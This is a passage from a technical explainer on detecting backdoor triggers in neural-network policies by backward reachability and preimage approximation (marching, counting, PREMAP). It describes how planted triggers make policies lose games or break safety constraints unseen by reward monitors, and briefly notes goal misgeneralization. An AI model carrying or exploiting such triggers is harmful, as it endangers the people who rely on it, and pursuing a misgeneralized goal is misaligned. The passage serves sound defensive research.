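# Finding the Triggers of Backdoored or Misaligned Policies by Backward Reachability

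## Triggers, dangerous actions and the idea of working backward

Backward reachability is a family of methods from control theory and formal verification for finding how a system can reach a bad outcome. The analyst first describes the outcome, such as a collision, and then computes the set of starting points that lead to it. When a neural network chooses the system's actions, the outcome may also be a forbidden action, and the starting points are observations the network might receive. Some of these may be triggers, inputs that switch the network from acceptable to dangerous behaviour. A trigger can exist because someone planted a hidden rule in the network, called a backdoor, or because training left a rare failure. An analyst who works backward does not have to guess what the trigger looks like.

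The claim that backward reachability can find triggers is an inference from the mathematics. No published study appears to have planted a backdoor in a policy and then recovered it by carrying sets backward through the network. Researchers developed the algorithms to verify ordinary controllers and classifiers, while those who study backdoors have mostly looked for them by other means.

### Policies and rollouts

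In a sequential decision problem, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. At each step, the state s fully describes the environment. The agent receives an observation o, often only part of that state, and picks an action a. The environment's dynamics then determine the next state s′, either with certainty or with a probability P(s′ | s, a). The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action, and a rollout is one simulated run of the policy in its environment. Policies are usually produced by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the function until its rollouts collect a high numerical reward.

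*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a backdoor research programme at the US intelligence agency IARPA, describes a small example called LavaWorld. An agent crosses a grid to a green goal square and dies if it steps on lava. The state is the whole grid, but the agent sees only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it, encoded as a 7 × 7 × 3 array of small integers. A policy for LavaWorld is therefore a function from 147 integers to one of a few moves.

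The policies are neural networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(h) = max(h, 0). The last layer outputs a score for each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score (some policies instead draw an action at random, with probabilities based on the scores). Once we fix which ReLU units are above zero, the network becomes a linear function, so linear conditions on its output become linear conditions on its input.

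### What makes a policy backdoored

A backdoored policy has a conditional defect, and Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, write the condition in two halves. Let x be an ordinary input, δ the trigger, and f_δ(x) the same input with the trigger in it. Then

π_backdoored(x) ≈ π_clean(x) and π_backdoored(f_δ(x)) ≈ π_target(f_δ(x)),

where π_target is whatever behaviour the attacker wants. Because of the left half, ordinary testing is a poor way to find the defect. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, ran a clean agent and a backdoored one through 1,000 lava-world episodes without the trigger. Both succeeded about 95% of the time.

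Papers differ on what counts as dangerous behavior. In *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), the triggered policy tries to lose the game. In *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the agent still completes its task and collects its reward, but when the trigger is present it violates a safety constraint, meaning that its expected cost exceeds a threshold κ. Someone who monitored only the reward would not notice the violation.

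*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) adds a requirement that the two halves leave out. A normally trained policy must do about equally well with and without the trigger. Otherwise, the "trigger" might be something that would disrupt any network, such as glare that hides the road. This requirement makes sense for a researcher who studies attacks and has both the backdoored and the normally trained policy, but a defender who has downloaded a single policy seldom has a normally trained counterpart to compare it with.

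### What a trigger can look like

The simplest trigger is a patch added to the observation. Kiourti and colleagues used a 3 × 3 pixel block in the upper left corner of the screen in six Atari games, in a shade that contrasts with the background. An attacker cannot edit pixels as freely in a physical setting. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used small printable patches on a TurtleBot3, a wheeled research robot. They point out that earlier work stayed mostly in simulation and often assumed that attackers could reliably manipulate what the policy observes.

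In a game with several players, the trigger can be a sequence of moves by another agent, so the attacker does not have to tamper with the victim's sensors, and no single observation has to look suspicious. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) tested this with pairs of simulated bodies that competed at sumo wrestling, racing to a finish line and blocking each other's way. The trigger was an opponent standing still for a short while. The victim's winning rate then fell by 17% to 37%, but without the trigger it played about as well as a normal agent. The victim's network has a memory, which it needs to keep failing after the opponent starts moving again.

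A trigger can also be an ordinary-looking feature of the environment. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) call a pattern that the environment can produce an in-distribution trigger, and one that it cannot produce, such as the patch of pixels, a simple trigger. In their lava world, the trigger is a short row of lava squares that forms a cross or a T with the main river of lava. Their agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the cross, and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

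Vyas and colleagues used the cross as an example and added a second, a single missing tile in the wall of the Atari game Breakout. An existing defence, which strips from each observation whatever does not resemble clean play, removed a white square in the corner of the screen but did not correct the missing tile. The wall with the missing tile looks like part of the game, but Vyas and colleagues say the mechanics of Breakout never produce it. It is in-distribution if Ω holds everything that looks like the game, but not if Ω holds only what play can reach, so the border of Ω is less sharp than the definition suggests. Anyone who searches for triggers has to choose between these two readings when deciding where to look.

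### Triggers that nobody planted

A policy can have a trigger that no attacker planted. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, at the time the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo then lets the opponent capture the whole group. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to most amateurs, and human experts have learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. KataGo's developer later added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new version of the attack that won 56% of its games against the retrained program, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

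KataGo's blunder is a lapse of skill, and calling the program misaligned would be a stretch. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes something closer to what alignment researchers mean by misalignment, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a changed environment but pursues the wrong goal. One agent still completed its levels competently but ignored the coins it had been rewarded for collecting in training. The change in environment acts as the trigger here, though no one designed it to be one.

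Image classifiers have similar weaknesses. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) presents small patches that work like planted triggers on networks trained on untampered data. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans" and trace them to shortcuts in the training data, as when a network learns to associate cows with grass.

A backward search looks for inputs that make the network produce a certain output. Which inputs do so depends on the network's weights, regardless of how those weights came about. The same computation can therefore find both planted and accidental triggers, but it cannot distinguish between them.

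### The forward question and the backward question

Most verification of neural networks runs forward. The analyst takes a set of inputs, bounds the set of outputs the network can produce from it (its image) and checks whether a forbidden output lies within the bounds. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes standard verification as a yes-or-no check of whether every input in the region leads to an acceptable output. The backward question is which inputs lead to a given output. In the paper's example, the output is a controller's action "drive left", and the answer is the set of all car positions at which the controller takes it. If the output is instead an action the controller must never take, the answer contains every trigger for that action, along with any other input that causes it.

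In symbols, let f be the network. Let C be the input domain, the bounded set of inputs over which the method searches, and let O be the dangerous-action set, the outputs that count as choosing a forbidden action. The preimage of O is

f⁻¹(O) = { x in C : f(x) in O }.

An invented policy with three ReLU units is enough to show the difference. It reads one number x between 0 and 10, the distance in metres to the car ahead, and accelerates whenever

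d(x) = 20 · [ReLU(x − 3) − 2 · ReLU(x − 3.1) + ReLU(x − 3.2)] − 1

is zero or more. Nearly everywhere the three units cancel out, d(x) equals −1 and the car holds back. Between 3 and 3.2 they leave a small spike, on which d climbs in a straight line to 1 and comes down again. A forward analysis, if it is exact, returns the range from −1 to 1. So the car can accelerate, but the range does not tell us at what distance.

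Working backward, we solve d(x) ≥ 0 on each side of the spike. The rising side gives 20(x − 3) − 1 ≥ 0, so x is at least 3.05. The falling side gives 20(3.2 − x) − 1 ≥ 0, so x is at most 3.15. The preimage is the interval from 3.05 to 3.15, which is one hundredth of the domain. A tester who tried a hundred random distances would miss it more than a third of the time.

Real networks have far too many straight pieces for this. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even the yes-or-no question is NP-complete, so no known algorithm answers it efficiently in every case. Practical methods therefore compute a simpler set that approximates the preimage. An over-approximation, such as the interval from 3 to 3.2 for the car, contains the whole preimage and possibly some harmless inputs. An under-approximation, such as the interval from 3.08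 to 3.12, contains only members of the preimage but may leave some out.

If an over-approximation is empty, the preimage inside it is empty too, so no input in C makes the network choose the forbidden action. This proves that C contains no trigger for that action, which no finite number of random trials over a continuous domain can do. A non-empty over-approximation proves very little, because it may contain no part of the preimage. For example, if we bound each of the car's three units separately over the whole range from 0 to 10, the upper bound on d is 275 and the over-approximation is the entire domain, which is correct but uninformative.

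Every point in an under-approximation is a real dangerous input, which anyone can check by running the network on it. However, an under-approximation can be empty even when dangerous inputs exist, because the method may be too coarse to find them.

Together, the two sets also bound the share of inputs that are dangerous. The car's under-approximation covers 0.4% of the domain and its over-approximation covers 2%, so the true share must lie between those figures (it is 1%). Zhang and colleagues use volumes this way to prove statements such as "the network picks the right parking lot on at least 90% of this region".

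### What a backward search needs

The analyst must first write down the target. This is easy if the network gives scores y₁, …, yₙ and action k is forbidden. The dangerous-action set is then all outputs with y_k − y_j ≥ 0 for every other action j, which are linear inequalities, as Zhang and colleagues require. But few actions are dangerous everywhere. A step forward is harmless on open floor but fatal in front of lava, and a backdoored sumo wrestler loses through a whole run of bad movements, none of which we could sensibly forbid. In such cases it is better to start from an unsafe state, one that the system must never reach, such as the agent on a lava square or the wrestler on the ground. The search must then work backward through the environment's dynamics as well as the network. The cost threshold in *PNAct* is even harder to write as a target, because it applies to an expected total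 over whole episodes rather than to a particular action or state.

The search also needs a bounded input domain. ReLU sends every negative number to zero, so a zero inside the network could have come from any number at or below zero. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) notes that the preimage of a deep network is in general unbounded, and that enclosing it in intervals is then useless. A common remedy is to restrict the inputs to a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input number, as in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025).

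The choice of the box C matters a great deal when searching for triggers, because an empty result rules out triggers only inside C. If C contains only observations that the environment can produce, the search can find the cross of lava but not the block of pixels in the corner of the Atari screen, which never appears in a clean game. Expanding C to every possible screen would include the block, but also an enormous number of meaningless images, some of which will probably lead to the forbidden action too. No single observation can contain a trigger that unfolds over several moves, so for an agent with a memory, C has to cover the contents of that memory or whole sequences of observations.

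Finally, a backward search requires access that not every defender has. Propagating a set backward through the layers requires the weights, and propagating it backward in time requires a model of the dynamics, or at least a simulator from which to estimate one. Vyas and colleagues assume a defender who has the network's architecture and weights and the original environment, which is about enough for a backward search. Guo and Huang assume a defender who can run the policy in a clean environment but cannot inspect its internals. Such a defender can still look for triggers by trying rollouts, as *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) does for trigger sequences, but if they find none, they have learned only that the rollouts they tried were safe.

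## Computing the exact set of dangerous inputs

For a small network, an analyst who has the weights can compute the preimage of the dangerous-action set exactly. The result is a list of polytopes, which are bounded regions defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Together they contain every dangerous input and no harmless ones. The computation goes through the network's linear pieces one by one, so it becomes impractical when there are too many to list.

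### Where a network is linear

For any given input, each hidden unit in the network is either on, meaning that the number entering its ReLU is positive, or off. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, call the list of which units are on and which are off the activation pattern. For all inputs with the same pattern, the network computes one linear formula, y = Gx + g, where the matrix G and vector g are fixed.

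Within a bounded input domain, these inputs also form a polytope. A unit switches on or off where the number entering it crosses zero, and that number is also a linear function of the input while the pattern holds. Each unit therefore contributes one linear inequality, and the inputs that satisfy all of them make up one cell. Together, the cells cover the domain.

A network with N hidden units has 2^N conceivable patterns, but many of them never occur, because the units in later layers depend on those in earlier ones. In an extended paper under the same title, Vincent and Schwager (2022) show a random network with two inputs and 20 hidden units that has about a million conceivable patterns but only 166 cells. They cite N^n as a better rule of thumb for a network with n inputs, which gives 400 here. But for 300 units and five inputs, it gives more than two trillion.

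### Carrying the dangerous set back through the layers

*The inverse problem for neural networks* describes how to work from the output to the input one layer at a time. Suppose the target is the set of outputs y with Ay ≤ c, where each row is one inequality. If the layer computes y = Wx + b, we substitute and get A(Wx + b) ≤ c, which is the same as

AWx ≤ c − Ab.

The number of inequalities stays the same, and we don't need to invert W. *The inverse problem for neural networks* gives an example in which the layer computes y = −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2 and the target is the interval from 2 to 3. The preimage is the infinite strip 0 ≤ −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ ≤ 1.

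The ReLU step takes more work, because ReLU sends many different numbers to zero. Suppose the same band is the target for the outputs of a ReLU layer with two units, and call their inputs z₁ and z₂. A unit is on when its input is positive, and we treat each combination of on and off separately. If both units are on, ReLU changes nothing, and we keep the part of the band where both numbers are positive. If only the second is on, the output is (0, z₂), which lies in the band as long as z₂ is at most 3.125. If only the first is on, the output is (z₁, 0), and −0.46z₁ would have to be zero or more, which is impossible for a positive z₁. If both are off, the output is (0, 0), which lies in the band, so every pair of numbers at or below zero belongs to the preimage. The preimage therefore consists of three regions, one from each case except the third.

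A layer of n units has 2ⁿ possible combinations of signs, and k layers can produce on the order of 2^(kn) regions. Many of these regions are empty, but the algorithm still has to find out which. The method goes back to a 1999 paper by Maire, when networks mostly used smooth activation functions that had to be approximated by linear pieces. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Nancy, Maillet and Barbier, 2022) solves a separate system of inequalities for every combination of signs in a layer. It concludes that the exponential running time makes the approach impractical for large networks.

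The worked examples are therefore small. Matoba and Fleuret construct exact preimages in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* to check that the networks decide as intended. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) studies a family of collision-avoidance networks with four inputs and one hidden layer of 21 units. The exact preimage of one advisory needed 131 polytopes on average, while an approximation needed 12 and ran 564 times faster. Zhang and colleagues gave their parking network a single hidden layer of 20 units so that it was small enough to compute the exact preimage for comparison.

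Where it is feasible, exact inversion can find inputs that a tester would be unlikely to try. *The inverse problem for neural networks* describes a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to imitate the parabola x²/20 for x between −20 and 20, where the parabola never rises above 20. The exact preimage of outputs between 100 and 105 consists of two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. The true parabola reaches those heights much closer to zero, at about 45 on either side, so a tester guided by the training data or the parabola would not have looked near 70. The same method shows that the preimage of all outputs at or below zero is empty, which proves that the network never outputs a negative number for any real x.

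### A toy policy with a known answer

An invented policy with a single hidden unit will serve as a test case for the other methods, because we can work out its dangerous inputs by hand. It reads two sensor values, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, so the input domain is the unit square. The hidden unit computes

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.98),

and the policy takes the dangerous action whenever 100h − 1 ≥ 0.

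We start from the dangerous action. The condition 100h − 1 ≥ 0 means that h is at least 0.01. If the unit is off, h is zero and the condition fails, so this case contributes nothing. If the unit is on, h equals x₁ + x₂ − 1.98, and the condition becomes

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.99.

Inside the unit square, this leaves a triangle in the upper right corner with vertices at (1, 1), (0.99, 1) and (1, 0.99). Its area is ½ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or one part in 20,000 of the domain. The policy behaves well unless both sensor readings are close to their maximum.

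The off case matters more than this example may suggest. If the policy instead took the dangerous action when 100h − 1 is below zero, h = 0 would satisfy the condition, and the preimage would include the whole region where the unit is off.

### What a solver's witness leaves open

Many verification tools never compute the preimage. Reluplex and Marabou, two solvers from Guy Katz and colleagues, encode the weights, the ReLU units, the input domain and the dangerous-action set as constraints on the same variables, then search for values that satisfy them all. If the solver finds such values, it reports SAT (satisfiable) and returns the input as a witness. If it proves that none exist, it reports UNSAT (unsatisfiable), meaning the input domain contains no dangerous input. These solvers can exclude whole groups of activation patterns without listing their cells.

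For the toy policy, a solver might return the point (0.997, 0.996). It could have returned the same point if half the square were dangerous, so we can't infer the size of the region. We also can't tell whether there are other regions. If the policy had a second hidden unit that caused the dangerous action near (0, 0), a witness from the opposite corner wouldn't reveal that region.

We also cannot infer the rule behind the behaviour from a single witness, such as whether x₁ has to be high, or x₂, or both. An analyst could exclude a small box around the witness and run the solver again, but the next witness may lie just outside the box, and a continuous region contains infinitely many points.

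Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that a yes-or-no answer cannot be used to rank two networks that both have at least one unsafe input. Developers who had the full set of unsafe inputs could add it to the training data or build a shield, a separate mechanism that blocks the unsafe action on those inputs. If the unsafe inputs come from a backdoor, a shield that covers only one of them would leave the rest of the trigger in place.

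### Marching from cell to cell

Vincent and Schwager's polyhedral marching computes the whole preimage, one cell at a time. It starts from any point in the domain, runs the network on it and writes down the inequalities that define the cell around it. Most of these are redundant because the others imply them, and the algorithm removes them by solving a series of small optimisation problems (linear programs). Each remaining inequality defines a face that the cell shares with a neighbour. To cross a face, the algorithm switches the unit whose inequality defines it, then checks the units in later layers, since the switch can change their inequalities too. It repeats this with every new neighbour until it has covered the domain.

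The dangerous part of a cell is easy to find because the network is linear there. The algorithm substitutes y = Gx + g into the inequalities of the dangerous-action set and keeps the part of the cell that satisfies them. On the toy policy, a march from the centre of the square starts in the cell where the unit is off. The output is −1 throughout that cell, so it contains nothing dangerous. In its only neighbour, across the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.98, the output is 100(x₁ + x₂) − 199, which is zero or more exactly on the corner triangle. The march ends after these two cells.

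Vincent and Schwager tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that verification researchers use as a standard benchmark. It has 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and selects one of five advisories. They checked Property 3, which forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They compared marching with Reluplex, Marabou and the face lattice method, an exact method that works layer by layer. The table gives the run times in seconds on one processor core.

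| Network | Result | Marching | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,7 | unsafe | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| 1,8 | unsafe | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| 3,8 | safe | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| 5,6 | safe | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

On the unsafe networks, marching could stop at the first cell that contained a forbidden input, but the face lattice method had to finish the whole computation before returning a result. On the safe networks, marching had to visit every cell in the region and took about twice as long as the face lattice method.

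Finding a trigger could take much longer than 0.01 seconds. That was the time to the first unsafe cell, and a march that short can have visited only a few cells, so the unsafe inputs must have been close to the starting point. None of these networks had a planted backdoor. A trigger that occupies one small cell far from the start would probably take a large part of the full march to find, and the full march can take many hours. Vincent and Schwager later applied the method to a network that models an aeroplane taxiing on a runway. The network took only two inputs, position and heading, but it had 93,298 cells, and listing them took 44 hours. They also report that no method has been shown to estimate the number of cells accurately without listing them, so an analyst cannot tell beforehand how long a march will take.

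If the analyst runs out of time, the polytopes found so far are still exact parts of the preimage, and together they form an under-approximation.

### Counting dangerous inputs

One can measure the size of the dangerous region instead of describing it. Marzari and colleagues define the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in the domain that violate a safety property. In a continuous domain, this is the fraction of the volume that those inputs occupy. The toy policy has a violation rate of 0.005%.

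Marzari and colleagues suggest reading the violation rate as the probability of an unsafe action, which is correct only if inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the domain. In normal use, a policy may never receive inputs from the corner of the square, but an attacker who knows about the corner can manipulate the sensors to produce them every time. For triggers, it is safer to treat the rate only as a measure of how large the dangerous set is.

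The exact algorithm uses a solver to check whether a box of inputs contains a dangerous input and whether it contains a harmless one. If either kind is missing, the box is finished. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats both checks on each half. Finally, it adds up the boxes that are wholly dangerous. On the toy policy, the half of the square with x₁ below 0.5 is finished at once, and further cuts close in on the upper right corner.

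But any box that the triangle's slanted edge runs through contains both kinds of input, however small the box, so the cutting would never end. Marzari and colleagues avoid this by rounding inputs to a fixed number of decimals, which leaves finitely many points to count. They write that a solver for continuous inputs would make the rounding unnecessary, but this is true only if the borders of the dangerous region run parallel to the axes.

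Rounding distorts small regions the most. With coordinates rounded to two decimals, the unit square has 10,201 points and the toy policy is dangerous on three of them, or 0.029%, which is almost six times the true rate. With three decimals, the precision used in most of the paper's experiments, the policy is dangerous on 66 of about a million points, or 0.0066%.

ProVe, an earlier tool from the same research group, stops cutting at a chosen precision instead. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes how ProVe takes a box of inputs and bounds the network's output with interval arithmetic. In the paper's example, bounds of −5 and 9 prove that the output never exceeds 10, but leave open whether it always stays below 5. When the bounds are too loose to decide, ProVe cuts the box in two and bounds the output more tightly on each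 half. It computes each bound forward through the network, but the unsafe boxes it collects identify the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs, which is the goal of backward reachability.

Corsi and colleagues used ProVe on thousands of policies for a grid game and for robot navigation. They report that inputs leading to unsafe actions can be concentrated in small regions of the domain, where ordinary testing is unlikely to find them, and that even a few such inputs can greatly affect safety. Nobody planted these failures, so some may be accidental triggers, although a small unsafe region may not be exploitable.

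Counting all the dangerous inputs is harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting them is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Their proof takes any logical formula that joins clauses of three terms each and turns it into a network whose inputs are 0 or 1. The network can express "at least one of q₁, q₂ and q₃ is true" as 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), and "not x" as 1 − x. Its last layer adds up the clause values, so the output equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are true. Each solution of the formula then corresponds to one dangerous input. A fast method for counting dangerous inputs would therefore also count the solutions of any such formula quickly, which no known method does.

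On three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact algorithm found violation rates of 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%, and took between 196 and 234 minutes on each. On networks with five or ten inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

Marzari and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples some dangerous inputs, cuts the domain so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the remaining box is small enough for an exact count, which the method multiplies by 2^s. On average this gives the right total, because each dangerous input remains after all the cuts with probability 2^(−s). To obtain a lower bound, the method repeats this procedure t times, divides each estimate by 2^β, and keeps the smallest result. The chance that this result is too high is at most 2^(−βt), or about 0.8% with their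 settings of β = 0.02 and t = 350. Applying the same procedure to the harmless inputs gives an upper bound.

With this method, Marzari and colleagues measured the violation rates of 34 ACAS Xu networks on Property 2, after exact counting had run out of time on all of them. Each measurement took about four hours, and the two bounds were 2.83 percentage points apart on average. For network 2,7, the violation rate lay between 2.35% and 5.22%. A different verifier had taken about eight seconds to check whether the same network violated the property at all. Property 2 says that "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so a violation means only that the network ranks "clear of conflict" last, not that it issues a forbidden advisory.

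The intervals are too wide to reveal a rare trigger. For network 3,3, the interval runs from 0% to 2.54%. Marzari and colleagues list this network among those that violate Property 2, but their own yes-or-no check found no violation in it. They also say that Property 3 holds for all 45 networks, although Vincent and Schwager had found violations in networks 1,7 and 1,8. Marzari and colleagues measured five other networks on Property 3, and all five intervals start at 0% and end between 2.26% and 2.88%. The dangerous corner of the toy policy is about 500 times smaller than these intervals, so a network with such a corner and a network with no dangerous inputs could produce the same interval.

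## Approximating the set by linear bounds and splitting

Exact inversion is slow because it handles every linear piece of the network separately. A faster approach bounds the network over a whole region of inputs with two linear functions, one that never rises above its output and one that never falls below it. The inputs that a linear function sends into the dangerous-action set form a single polytope, which is easy to compute. If the two functions are too far apart to be informative, we split the region in half and bound the network again on each half.

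### Bounding a ReLU with two lines

Let z be the number that enters a ReLU unit, and suppose z stays between l and u for every input in the region. If u is zero or less, the unit is inactive and its output is zero throughout. If l is zero or more, the unit is active and its output equals z. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, because it may be on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Zhang and colleagues bound an unstable unit with two lines:

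αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. It is exact for negative z when α is 0 and for positive z when α is 1. Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so an algorithm can adjust α to tighten the result without losing the guarantee.

To bound the whole network, we use a technique called linear relaxation, which works backward from the output. Suppose action k is forbidden, and one condition for danger is y_k − y_j ≥ 0. This difference is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. For an upper bound, we replace each unstable unit with its upper line if its weight is positive, and with its lower line if its weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the numbers entering the layer, which are weighted sums of the units one layer earlier. We repeat the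 replacement until only the network's inputs remain. For a lower bound, we swap the two lines. We find the limits l and u for each hidden unit by the same procedure, treating that unit as the output.

Let g(x) be the difference y_k − y_j, and let g_low(x) and g_up(x) be its two linear bounds. Then

g_low(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ g_up(x) for every x in the region.

If g_low(x) ≥ 0, then g(x) ≥ 0, so the inputs that satisfy g_low(x) ≥ 0 for every other action j are all dangerous and form an under-approximation of the dangerous set. If g(x) ≥ 0, then g_up(x) ≥ 0, so the inputs that satisfy g_up(x) ≥ 0 for every j include all the dangerous ones and form an over-approximation.

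### The toy policy under linear bounds

The toy policy takes the dangerous action when 100h − 1 ≥ 0, where h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.98). Its exact dangerous set is the corner triangle x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.99, with area 0.00005.

Over the whole unit square, the number entering the unit ranges from −1.98 to 0.02. The upper line is then h ≤ 0.01(x₁ + x₂), which gives

100h − 1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.

The over-approximation is therefore x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. This is half the square, or 10,000 times the true area.

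The quality of the lower bound depends on α. With α = 1, the condition 100α(x₁ + x₂ − 1.98) − 1 ≥ 0 becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.99, so the under-approximation is exactly the triangle. At α = 0.8 it covers 56% of the triangle, and at α = 0.5 it is the single point (1, 1). With α = 0, the condition becomes −1 ≥ 0, so the under-approximation is empty.

Splitting improves the upper bound. If we cut the square at x₁ = 0.5, the unit is inactive on the left half, so that half contains nothing dangerous. We then keep halving the box that contains the corner (1, 1), along one side and then the other. In a corner box of side w, the number entering the unit ranges from 0.02 − 2w to 0.02, and the upper bound leaves

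x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 − w.

This is a triangle of area w²/2. Halving each side six times reduces w to 1/64 and the area to about 0.00012, a little over twice the true value. The twelve cuts also produce twelve other boxes, and the upper bound rules out danger in all of them.

We can also split on the neuron instead of an input. The network is linear on each side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.98, so one split gives the exact triangle.

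The toy policy is easy because one neuron encodes the whole trigger, which leaves only one relaxation error to remove. The car policy, which accelerates between 3.05 and 3.15 metres, forms its spike from three units that cancel out nearly everywhere. Linear relaxation bounds each unit separately with lines, so it loses the cancellation. Over the full range from 0 to 10, setting α = 1 for the middle unit gives the upper bound 123 − 12.4x, so the over-approximation runs from 0 to 9.92. With α = 0, it runs from about 0.04 to 10. The lower bound never rises above −1 for any choice of slopes, so the under-approximation is empty.

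Three neuron cuts, at 3, 3.1 and 3.2, make the answer for the car exact. A trained network may have hundreds of unstable units across several layers, and a planted trigger could depend on many of them. Nobody appears to have tried splitting on a planted trigger, so we don't know how many cuts a real one would need.

### PREMAP's loop

PREMAP, the tool from Zhang and colleagues, automates the choice of cuts and slopes. It keeps a list of regions, each with its own polytope, and refines them in a loop.

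First, it chooses the region where the polytope and the true preimage differ most in volume. It estimates both volumes by drawing random points in the region and counting how many fall in each set.

Next, PREMAP cuts the region in two, either on an input or on a neuron. To cut on an input, it tries every input and keeps the one that most improves the approximation. To cut on a neuron, it picks the unstable neuron that divides the sampled points most evenly. Input cuts work well for policies with few inputs, because a single cut can make many neurons stable at once. Trying every pixel of an image takes too much computation, so PREMAP uses neuron cuts for images.

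The tool then computes linear bounds on the two halves and adjusts the slopes α to enlarge an under-approximation or shrink an over-approximation. Counting the sampled points in the polytope gives no gradient, so the tool uses a smooth score that partly counts points that narrowly miss the polytope. For each neuron it has cut, it also adjusts a multiplier β ≥ 0, which includes that neuron's condition, such as z ≤ 0, in the bounds for the rest of the network.

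Finally, PREMAP replaces the region's old polytope with the two new ones. The union of all polytopes is a valid approximation after every round, so the user can stop at any time. If the loop continues until it has cut every unstable neuron, the union is the exact preimage.

On the parking network, PREMAP took 1.1 seconds to compute an under-approximation that covered about 95% of the preimage. The exact method of Matoba and Fleuret took 3,175 seconds. On the VCAS collision-avoidance networks, which have four inputs, PREMAP took 10.8 seconds on average to compute an under-approximation with about 91% coverage, compared with 6,363 seconds for exact inversion.

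Zhang and colleagues also tested three controllers that were too large for exact inversion. Cartpole balances a pole on a moving cart, Lunarlander lands a spacecraft, and Dubinsrejoin steers an aircraft back to its leader. The loop stopped when the under-approximation reached an estimated 75% of the preimage's volume, or when the over-approximation fell to 125%. The table gives the results for the largest input region they tried on each controller.

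| Controller | Hidden units | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 2 layers of 64 | 66 polytopes, 30.6 s | 22 polytopes, 11.5 s |
| Lunarlander | 2 layers of 64 | 97 polytopes, 76.2 s | 90 polytopes, 72.3 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 2 layers of 256 | 677 polytopes, 589.9 s | 43 polytopes, 41.5 s |

The target outputs were ordinary actions, such as pushing the cart left or firing the main engine, so the times are weak evidence of how long a small, isolated region would take.

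The image experiments come closer to a patch trigger. Zhang and colleagues took an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier with six layers of 100 units and let every pixel in a small patch of an image take any value. They under-approximated the set of patches that leave the classification correct. Any harmful patch must lie outside this under-approximation, so low coverage leaves many patches that could still be harmful.

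For a 7 × 7 patch in the corner, PREMAP reached 86% coverage in about six seconds. For an 8 × 7 patch there, it reached only 21.4% after 677 seconds and 954 polytopes. Without the multipliers β, coverage was 3.3%. Patches in the centre were harder, probably because central pixels affect the output more. PREMAP reached 43% coverage for a 4 × 4 patch there.

A 3 × 3 patch in the centre reached full coverage with a single polytope. But PREMAP estimates coverage from sampled points, so there could still be a few harmful patches that no sample hit, even at a coverage of 1.0. To rule them out, an analyst can compute the minimum of each linear lower bound over the whole box of patches. This takes almost no time, because a linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner. If every minimum is zero or more, no patch in the box changes the classification of that image.

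### Assuming the dangerous output

PREMAP bounds the hidden units using the inputs in a region. But we are only interested in inputs that lead to the dangerous action, which gives us extra information about the hidden units. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) uses this information in an algorithm called INVPROP.

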